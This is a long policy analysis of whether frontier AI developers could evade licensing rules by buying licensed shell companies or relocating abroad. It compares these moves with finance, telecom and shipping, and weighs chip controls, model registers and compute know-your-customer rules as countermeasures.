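# Buying a licence or moving abroad: could firms avoid frontier AI rules as they have avoided financial and telecom rules?

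## Licences, control and jurisdiction: how the two moves work

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies to it, without much changing what the business does. Banks, brokers, payment companies and telephone carriers have all done this, and two methods recur. A firm that lacks a licence can buy a company that has one. A firm can also avoid a country's rules by operating from a place where they do not apply, often while serving the same customers.

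Governments are now writing rules for frontier AI, and one bill before the US Congress would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce, and frontier models as the most capable of these. A company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, is a frontier developer. Here, an AI licence means official permission that a developer must have before it trains or releases a frontier model. Whether firms could get around this requirement by buying a licence or moving abroad depends first on what the licence applies to.

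### What a licence attaches to

A licence lets a particular holder do a particular thing in a particular territory. The holder is usually a registered company. The first move, buying a licence, relies on the fact that a company stays the same legal person when its shareholders change.

In American financial technology, for example, firms that lend or move money often need licences from individual states. The law firm Goodwin, which advises investors who want to buy such firms, states in a primer that these licences cannot be transferred. A buyer who acquires only a lender's software, contracts and customer list therefore gets no licence. Buyers instead purchase the company's shares, so the company keeps its licence while control passes to the buyer.

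Regulators know this, so they also look at the people behind the company. An individual who takes a controlling stake in a state licensee must provide financial information and fingerprints and undergo a background investigation, as must new directors. Goodwin finds this policy understandable, because a regulator with authority to approve the first owners should have authority over later ones too. The business itself must also meet some conditions, such as having a minimum net worth, a surety bond and a responsible person on the staff, so a company that has lost its money and employees may have trouble keeping its licence long enough to sell it.

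Whether a firm needs a licence also depends on what it does. Lending, loan broking, debt collection and money transmission can each require a separate licence, and a firm can sometimes redesign its service to fall outside the definition of a licensed activity. Goodwin mentions payment firms that use special accounts at a partner bank and then argue that they need no licence. Such firms often have a legal memorandum setting out the argument, which a careful buyer asks to see.

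A licence from one state is valid only in that state, so firms have to collect several, and many of these firms keep a chart of all fifty states. Territorial limits also give firms a reason to move. If a rule applies only within a jurisdiction, a firm can avoid it by doing the work elsewhere.

A legislator writing an AI rule has the same choices, and can also choose whether to license the developer or approve each model separately. This matters a good deal for purchases, because a firm that buys a licensed developer can go on developing models, while a firm that buys a company with one approved model needs new approval for the next.

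### The terms in one invented case

Suppose that Corvid, an imaginary company, wants to train and release a large model in a country called Arland. Arland requires an AI licence from anyone whose training run passes a compute threshold. This is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties begin. How regulators should count it is disputed. A licence application takes a year, and Corvid does not want to wait.

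Pell, a small laboratory, got a licence two years ago, then ran out of money and laid off its researchers. It still has an office and a bank account. Pell is now a licensed shell, a company with little or no business that is valued mainly for its licence. Corvid buys Pell's shares and moves its project into the company. The sale is a change of control, which happens when power over a licensed company passes to a new owner, through a share sale or otherwise. Arland's law may require prior approval, which means Corvid cannot take over until the regulator consents, or it may only require Corvid to notify the regulator.

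The regulator may not know who controls Pell. If a holding company buys Pell, the holding company's register might show only a lawyer's name, even though Corvid's founder is Pell's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Corvid could also gain de facto control, which is real power over a company without a majority of the votes. It could take a small stake, lend Pell the money it needs to operate, send in its own engineers and sign a contract that prevents Pell from releasing anything without Corvid's agreement.

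Corvid might also use Pell, which earns almost nothing, to avoid Arland's heaviest duties if companies with low revenue are exempt from them. Attribution deals with this by counting a controlling company's revenue or activity as that of the company it controls, so Pell is legally as large as Corvid.

A year later Arland tightens its rules, and Corvid moves its head office to Besmark. Besmark belongs to a shared market with passporting, which lets a firm licensed in one member state serve the whole market (the EU is the usual example). If Arland is also a member, Corvid can serve Arland's customers on its Besmark licence. If Arland is outside the market, Corvid needs Arland's permission to sell there only if Arland's law has extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to firms outside the country because of their customers or effects inside it. Otherwise, Corvid can keep serving Arland's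 customers without following Arland's rules.

Arland could also adopt a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for compute, which would require cloud providers to establish who is renting large amounts of AI computing power. This would make it harder for Corvid to train in Arland's data centres under another name. Under entity-based regulation, duties would depend on features of the company, such as its research spending, rather than features of a single model. Corvid would then gain little by reducing a training run to fit below a threshold.

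### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Some of what Corvid did is plainly lawful. A firm avoids a rule when it lawfully changes the facts the rule applies to, for example by openly buying a licence holder with any consent the law requires, or by moving its head office and obeying the law of its new home. A firm evades a rule when it breaks the law, for example by giving the regulator a false owner's name or selling without a required licence. A government needs inspectors, records and penalties to deal with evasion, but it has to change the rule to deal with avoidance.

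Much of the relevant conduct fits neither description well. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use an older word, "avoision", for conduct that keeps to the letter of the law, runs against its purpose, and leaves the firm better off than simply complying would. In one of their examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified. Corvid's small stake in Pell, backed by loans and a veto, would also be avoision if Arland's law defined control by votes alone.

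A firm that relies on a rule's literal wording can still lose in court, depending on how the court reads the rule. Yew and colleagues also note that several defendants in American patent cases have relied on an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue, and have lost.

The EU AI Act, the subject of their paper, gives firms reasons to look for gaps and to be careful about using them. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A frontier developer could easily afford €400,000 but would lose far more if a regulator delayed or refused a release, so it has a stronger motive to avoid a licensing requirement than a reporting duty. Yew and colleagues concede that they found little documented avoision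 of the Act so far, since it is new, so they argue from what firms did under other laws. Their taxonomy is best read as a list of gaps to check, and it does not estimate how often firms will use them.

### A game in three steps

A firm's first move seldom settles the matter, because the government can respond. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes this exchange as a game. It defines evasion as moving an activity to a jurisdiction with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original country. "Relocation" is a clearer word for this, because it need not involve breaking the law and most of it would count as avoidance under the distinction above.

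In the first step, a government decides whether to regulate. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory. Lancieri and colleagues think this is sensible because a government has its police, agencies and staff at home, finds violations there more easily, and can deal with most conduct without acting abroad.

Once a government sets a rule, firms decide whether to comply, relocate or leave the market. Heavier rules make the alternatives to compliance more attractive, but how easily a firm can escape them by relocating depends on what it sells. A carmaker that shifts production abroad still has to bring its cars through a port, where officials can seize them. An online gambling company has no goods to seize at a port, and governments that ban it struggle to block its website.

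Google Books is the case closest to AI. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully relied on fair use, a defence in American copyright law. Copyright law is territorial, so the scanning created no liability in the EU, although readers there could use the service. Lancieri and colleagues liken the scanning to training and the display of snippets to deployment. If the comparison holds, a rule on training binds only developers who train inside the country, whereas a rule on release or use binds any developer with customers there. A frontier developer is only partly mobile. Its finished model is a file that can easily be sent abroad, but the data centres it depends on are large, fixed and easy to find.

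In the third step, the government either tolerates the relocation or extends its law. When cartels became international, competition authorities in the United States and the EU extended the reach of their law by prosecuting any agreement that raised domestic prices, wherever the firms had made it. In 2018, after a federal appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which obliges American companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored.

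The steps can repeat, and Lancieri and colleagues see four places where they may come to rest:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or expects enforcement to cost too much.
- Firms comply, because relocation is expensive or because they expect the government to follow them.
- Some firms comply and others get round the rule, and the government lives with the result.
- Firms withdraw from the market.

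They add that relocation seems relatively rare, even among firms with digital products, partly because firms foresee the third step. This would be encouraging for AI regulators if it held generally, but the evidence is a set of well-chosen cases. The pattern also depends on the government's threat being believable, and a small country that a developer could do without cannot make the same threat as the United States or the EU.

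A country can profit from lax rules by attracting firms that want them. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base inside the EU and drew in technology companies, leaving other member states with part of the cost. When several countries extend their laws abroad, a firm may face conflicting duties that it cannot escape by moving, and may have to build separate versions of its product or give up some markets. Lancieri and colleagues say this is partly why extraterritorial laws remain the exception.

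For AI, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect a mixture of fragmentation and occasional cooperation. They doubt that the world will settle on common rules, or that there will be a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's standard everywhere, as Apple did with USB-C chargers for iPhones. In a shorter account of the same work, they read President Trump's AI order of January 2025 as a possible invitation to move operations to a more permissive United States. That reading is now dated, because by June 2026 the American government had begun restricting access to particular models.

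The game doesn't include buying a licence holder, but its steps fit that case well enough. A government creates a licence, a firm buys a company that has one, and the government responds by vetting new owners. Many American states already vet new owners of the lenders and payment firms that Goodwin describes. A purchase, however, leaves the licensed company in the regulator's territory, where the regulator may be able to refuse consent or withdraw the licence. After a relocation, the people and machines may be gone, and the regulator's main remaining leverage is access to the home market.

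### The AI rules in December 2026

The licensing bills are recent, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

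Under FRONTIER, licences would go to independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that assess developers, rather than to the developers themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue them, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's (2026) summary of the July version. Under that design, the purchase of a verifier might be worth worrying about.

The prospects of all three are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse.

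The federal government's interim arrangements are harder to classify. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models for review before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

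Those events explain why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calling the framework voluntary in name only. The label fairly describes the pressure on developers, but the framework is still legally voluntary. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and did not publish it. Conner points out that this leaves even the range of models it covers unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a new owner would inherit a completed review, or what would happen if a developer moved abroad.

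The AI rules that are already law do not require a licence. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models but does not make them obtain a permit first. It also applies to companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained powers on 2 August to inspect models, block market access and fine providers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether companies that signed its code of practice follow it.

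California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration had already opened by November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These laws do not require firms to obtain permission, so a firm cannot get around them by buying a licence. It might try to escape their duties by appearing small, because the California and New York laws use revenue to separate a "large frontier developer" from the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with the draft federal Great American AI Act, which would not count a company with gross revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer at all.

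Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute are still proposals. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Proposed | Approval before release of an advanced model |
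| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Proposed; discussion draft | Government testing and power to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (US House) | Proposed | Independent verification and power to block dangerous models |
| US federal pre-release access | Voluntary; framework unpublished | Government review of up to 30 days |
| EU AI Act | Law | Duties on providers that serve the EU market, wherever they are |
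| California SB 53 | Law; in force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| KYC rules for compute (US) | Proposed | Identity checks on customers of cloud providers |

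## The case that AI licensing would be bought around or left behind

Some critics of AI licensing expect strict rules to cover fewer and fewer developers, because firms would buy a company that already has a licence or move abroad. These critics disagree about whether that would be bad. Some fear that dangerous work would move to places where nobody supervises it. Others welcome the possibility that firms could leave, because the risk of losing AI companies gives a government a reason to write better rules.

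### An offshore industry for AI

In *Offshore*, an essay for Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) compares AI regulation with the fight against money laundering. In offshore finance, a trust in Liechtenstein can own a Jersey company that controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own an oligarch's yacht and Miami apartment. Investigators need help from several governments to follow the chain.

Nussbaum then imagines a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country using a text-generating model without safeguards. Its home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs the model. The holding company licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. This would be awkward for a licensing authority, which needs a company to license, because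 the developer, the operator and the owner of the machines are separate companies in separate countries.

Yew and colleagues describe a milder version under the EU AI Act. A provider could run its models outside the EU and pass the output to a person there, who then makes a decision affecting people in the EU. The provider could argue that only the human decision, not the AI output, had entered the EU.

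Nussbaum also cites shipping. Owners register large ships in Panama or Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to escape costlier rules on safety, tax and working conditions. If they can do this with huge objects that are easy to track, Nussbaum reasons, software owners should be even harder to control. The comparison is weaker than it looks for frontier AI. A ship on the high seas is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, but the owner of a data centre in Texas cannot choose to put it under Bermuda's law.

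Nussbaum concedes that the most effective systems of 2023 were large and expensive, and that their owners had much to lose from irresponsible behaviour. The argument therefore relies on models becoming smaller and spreading to less constrained organisations. Abiri, who opposes loosening AI rules, gives figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that support this for older capabilities. Training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022. But the frontier has moved too, and Abiri cites an OpenAI analysis that put the cost of a single five-gigawatt data centre at up to $100 billion. Nussbaum's offshore firm is therefore plausible as a user of cheap or copied models but much less plausible as a frontier developer, so a licence aimed only at frontier developers might never have covered it.

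### What the industry has warned of

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) argued that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states were passing their own AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Abiri attributes to OpenAI a warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but the submission describes American developers staying at home, paying for compliance and falling behind competitors that a state regulator can hardly reach. OpenAI was asking the federal government to override such state laws and offer a voluntary partnership instead, so it had an interest in making them look costly.

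OpenAI warned in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that complex, expensive copyright requirements would give developers incentives to train elsewhere. It was responding to a British proposal to let copyright holders opt out of AI training. OpenAI wrote that developers choose where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance, and that researchers would follow because talent gathers where training takes place. It added that developers would probably give the British market a lower priority if Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries.

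The same response shows the limits of the warning. OpenAI described large infrastructure projects as long-term commitments of capital and people, which suggests that a firm can more easily choose where to build its next data centre than move an existing one. It also objected to applying British copyright law to training that is lawful in other countries, saying this would infringe national sovereignty. That objection supports the warning, because training abroad lets a firm avoid British copyright law only if that law does not extend abroad.

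*Permission to Learn*, from the British think tank Onward, predicts an "exodus" of top AI companies if Britain becomes a harder place to train and adopt AI than even the EU. It says companies would "simply continue to train their models elsewhere", and the word "continue" suggests that much of the training already happens abroad. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that capital and talent will leave the United States if it copies the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms.

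These forecasts come from groups that oppose the rules, and they contain few numbers. Abiri found one in a survey by the British group Tech Nation, in which 43 per cent of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation linked the outflow to a shortage of capital for growing companies and specialised talent, so the survey is poor evidence about regulation.

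TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported in September 2026 that American officials and AI executives had urged G20 governments not to regulate AI. But companies also dislike arbitrary treatment. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. If so, companies may not find the most lenient country the most attractive.

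### Exit as a check on governments

Human Progress' July 2025 article *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* also compares AI to shipping, but approvingly. The United States registered half of the world's merchant shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57 per cent today. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong together now register over half. Human Progress asks whether AI would go the same way if the American government tried to license it, and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as new "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. The figures show that an industry can change its legal home almost completely, but they do not separate the effect of licensing from that of taxes or wages. A start-up that registers in Estonia for the country's tax rules is also very different from a frontier developer.

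The case for competition between governments does not depend on the shipping figures. Human Progress argues that a McDonald's serves its customers better because there is a Burger King across the street, and that governments need the same pressure. A regulator without rivals can keep adding requirements and protect established companies from new ones. Much of the damage is hard to see because it consists of products that nobody built. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, counts lost services, higher prices and fewer jobs as part of this hidden damage. When companies can leave, some of the damage shows up as lost investment and tax revenue, which gives the government a reason to drop rules that achieve little. This pressure can work even if few companies leave, as long as officials believe that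 they could.

Governments could also copy one another. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of developers, users and regulators, suggests as a topic for later research that developers may move to regimes they prefer while regulators imitate the more successful ones. If officials judge success by investment, they may copy the leniency of the country that attracts the most, even where a stricter rule was useful.

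The other camp fears this. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage, and that the safest choice for a developer might be the riskiest for society. But it agrees with Human Progress that complicated regulation favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff when small firms cannot.

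The restaurant comparison fails because people harmed by a dangerous model, unlike unhappy diners, may not be able to go elsewhere. When governments compete for AI companies, the companies choose among the rules, while the people harmed may live in a third country and have no say in either government's decision. Competition between governments works best when a country that writes bad rules suffers for it, so it works poorly for risks that cross borders, which are the kind the licensing bills mostly address.

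Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* expects a race to the bottom wherever companies can easily choose their jurisdiction. Its main example is Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on the companies registered there and has lost Tesla and SpaceX to Texas. Nussbaum likewise expects American states to act as havens inside the country. But reincorporation mostly changes which state's company law applies, and a licence requirement triggered by training or releasing a model would still cover a developer that had reincorporated.

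Competition does not always favour the laxest government either. After the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, Austria reportedly urged the EU to try to attract the company. Toma (2026) observes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that legal predictability, once supposedly a reason to avoid Europe, had become a selling point. Toma doubts that it would be enough, because a company in Europe would still depend on American chips, cloud providers and computing capacity.

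### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the view combines both moves, buying and leaving:

1. Software and skilled staff can move easily between countries.
2. One lenient country is enough to receive them.
3. Compliance costs differ from country to country, so firms gain by choosing.
4. A licence has a market price, so a firm that stays can buy a company that holds one.
5. Strict rules therefore bind only the firms that choose to stay and accept them.

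Some of the argument's premises have better evidence than others. Yew and colleagues quote Robert Litan's 1998 testimony, given when the EU's privacy directive was new, in which he doubted that any agency could discipline website operators who moved their servers offshore. Google later argued in court that an Illinois law on biometric data did not reach processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois, and processing them elsewhere did not remove that connection with the state. Frontier AI computation is also hard to move, and Toma estimates that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's frontier computing capacity. Inference Magazine expects moving to become easier as companies give more of their work to AI agents, which can run in any data centre, but it concedes that managers, shareholders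 and major markets still tie firms to places.

Some country will very probably be lenient. Thierer argues that many nations would never agree to forgo AI capabilities while their adversaries advance, and Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. Even *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes to regulate AI through the companies that rent out computing power, lists "regulatory flight" among its unsolved problems and notes that a developer might move only its workloads. It is less certain that one lenient country would be enough. It would need electricity and advanced chips, or access to them, and the developer would have to be able to sell from there to its existing customers. China has the scale but is not lenient in every respect. By Abiri's account, a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE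 Bot by about six months.

Compliance costs plainly differ between jurisdictions, but commentators disagree about how much this matters. Thierer told Congress that Europe had "decimated" its digital technology sector with over-regulation. Abiri, relying on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, attributes Europe's lag far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than to regulation. In the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, a firm moves to reduce its compliance costs only if the saving exceeds the cost of relocating.

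The claim about buying licences comes mainly from finance, where crypto exchanges have bought licensed companies. Nussbaum and Human Progress write only about moving. Suppose that waiting a year for its own licence would cost Corvid, the imaginary developer that wants to buy the licensed shell Pell, $300 million. If Corvid could take control of Pell and use its licence immediately, it would pay up to about $300 million for the company. If the regulator took nine months to vet Corvid, the purchase would save only three months, worth about $75 million, and any risk of refusal would further lower the price Corvid would pay. A licence is therefore valuable to a buyer only if the law lets its benefits pass with the company.

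Even if all of this is true, the conclusion follows only if the strict country's law has no effective reach beyond its borders. And rules that bind only the firms that choose to stay may still bind nearly all firms if leaving is expensive.

### What would count against each camp

Neither Nussbaum nor Human Progress says what evidence would change their minds, but their arguments imply some. The fear that developers would move abroad would be wrong if developers facing an expensive licensing rule stayed and complied even though a cheaper country was open to them. It would also be wrong if the rule still applied to developers that left, or if they lost their customers. The rule has to be expensive because staying under a light reporting duty proves very little. A threat to leave also proves little until a company carries it out. For purchases, the equivalent evidence would be regulators refusing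 unsuitable buyers so often, or reviewing them so slowly, that licensed shells sell for almost nothing.

Another weakness of Nussbaum's version is that the offshore industry would have little to work with if the most dangerous capabilities stayed for years with a few large firms that have much to lose.

The argument for competition between governments depends on firms having a real option to leave. If lenient countries attracted company registrations but no frontier training, the threat of losing developers would put little pressure on other governments. The argument also depends on firms leaving bad rules more readily than good ones. Human Progress's position would gain support if a country repealed a useless paperwork requirement after developers left and harm did not increase. It would be heavily undermined if a country dropped a test that had been catching dangerous faults because a neighbour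 did not require one.

Both camps predict that developers would leave, so evidence that they stay put would weaken both arguments. If developers did leave, the camps' remaining disagreement would be about what happened to the people exposed to the models, wherever those people lived.

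## The case that frontier AI rules can be made to hold

People who think strict rules can work point out that a frontier developer needs advanced chips, data centres, a great deal of capital and customers who can pay. They expect firms to look for ways round a licence, so they want governments to control something a developer cannot do without.

### Few, large and visible

Few companies develop frontier AI models. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the Center for American Progress names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

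Outsiders can also see much of what developers do with these machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. If researchers without legal powers can estimate this, a regulator that can demand records should be able to do so more accurately.

Very few companies can make AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in producing AI chips have only one to three. Belfield and co-authors also estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could track them closely and leave the rest of the electronics trade alone.

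In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why a rule has to take effect before training ends. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models, meaning the numbers that training produces, take up about one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Relocation is therefore much harder before training than after it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development, a much more drastic aim than licensing, but the point about timing applies to both.

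Epoch AI points out that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, and a newcomer could rent some of it. A regulator would therefore need information from the companies that own the data centres as well as from the leading developers.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield proposes to make access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. Within a country, a developer would have to tell the government about a large training run in advance, and later perhaps get approval for it. The developer would also report on its security and let outside experts test the model. A company that refused could not get enough chips for frontier training.

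In the international version, an International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether countries applied them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed the check. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept international safeguards. The agreement could start with few members, because the companies that matter most are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

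Enforcement would begin with a register of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have an identity number and a record of who held it. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to check its buyers.

If Besmark, the imaginary country to which Corvid moved its head office, offered developers freedom from safety rules, it would be what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Besmark could keep the chips it already had, but they would fall behind within a few years, and Corvid could not stay at the frontier without new ones. Because the shortage would take time to hurt, Corvid might first be able to train one or two models, which might be all it wanted.

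Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and efforts to make chips elsewhere. It might also look unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to countries without nuclear weapons, and would probably add to tension with China. In September 2024, Belfield judged that smuggling had so far been small and that independent supply chains were years if not decades away.

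Better training methods may be the larger problem. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could match it with about 1,200 chips after four years at the slowest rate, or about 28 chips after two years at the fastest. Control over chips could still restrain companies that want the largest and newest models, but it would be much less effective at stopping anyone from gaining a particular capability.

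The proposal also needs chip-producing countries to keep their policies steady, which the United States has not done. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how President Trump scrapped President Biden's rule on worldwide AI chip exports in May 2025. He later relaxed controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200 and put a 25 per cent tariff on them, while Congress was pushing for tighter controls. A country that expects the conditions to change with the next president has little reason to build a licensing system in return for chips.

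In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), tightened the policy again, announcing a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent is based there. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, though it excludes many American-owned buyers. One of the five is Brazil, where the firm in Nussbaum's offshore example leased its data centre.

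This rule is meant to keep computing power from China, and it does not require developers to accept safety testing. But it shows that the American government can attach conditions to chips after they leave the country and is willing to take a subsidiary's parent company into account. Belfield's proposal would use a similar system to impose different conditions.

### Making buyers check

Governments also control access to their own markets. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Before offering a model in the country, a developer would tell the government the model's size, what data went into it, which tests the developer ran and what risks the developer knows of. The developer would not have to pass any test.

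The scheme relies on commercial customers for enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country, and Hadfield would apply the same idea to companies that buy AI services. If Arland adopted the scheme, a bank there could not lawfully use Corvid's model without checking that Corvid had registered it, wherever Corvid was based. The government could also suspend a registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model.

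The register would work best against a developer that sells to large companies, which have lawyers and something to lose. It would do little about a developer that gives its model away or wants it only for its own use. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that it downloads and runs internally.

### Whether rivals are unregulated

The warnings about relocation assume that developers could find somewhere with fewer rules. Many American politicians make a related claim, that the United States must avoid regulation because China will not hold back. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer. If every country drops its safeguards to outrun the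 others, all of them are exposed to the same dangerous systems, hence the phrase "mutually assured deregulation".

Abiri calls the idea of China as a "wild west" largely a myth. A developer that moved there would not avoid paperwork. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required companies to file information about their algorithms and undergo security assessments before offering generative AI to the public. Companies had registered 346 services by March 2025.

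Abiri also reports evidence of leniency in China's rules. The Chinese government removed a general licensing requirement from the 2023 rules before adopting them, and most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes China's approach as strategically lenient. The government kept strict control over content, including a duty to respect "core socialist values". But a company fleeing an American test for, say, help with biological weapons might not meet an equivalent test in China. The Chinese rules are therefore better evidence against the claim that China has no regulation than against the fear that its regulation is lighter.

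Abiri argues that a regulator can be both strict and fairly quick if it has enough money, common procedures and fixed deadlines. Abiri uses this to explain why the median review time for new drugs in America fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the drug regulator collect fees from companies in 1992 and passed later reforms. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

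Faster decisions would also make licensed shells less valuable. If Arland cut its one-year wait to about four and a half months, the same proportional cut the American drug regulator made, the most Corvid would pay for Pell would fall from $300 million to about $110 million. A government can therefore discourage such purchases by deciding faster, without banning them.

Belfield's argument depends on chips being a serious obstacle, however, and Abiri's evidence suggests they may not be. To show that leads do not last, Abiri notes that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's performance using chips that American export rules had deliberately limited. Those figures are old by the standards of the field, but if capabilities still spread at anything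 like that rate, withholding chips would delay a determined rival by months, which would strengthen Abiri's case against racing.

Some developers have asked for rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers give up little by supporting rules until a regulator delays a release. The institute also found that OpenAI's proposal was far more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess them.

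### Rules for the company instead of the model

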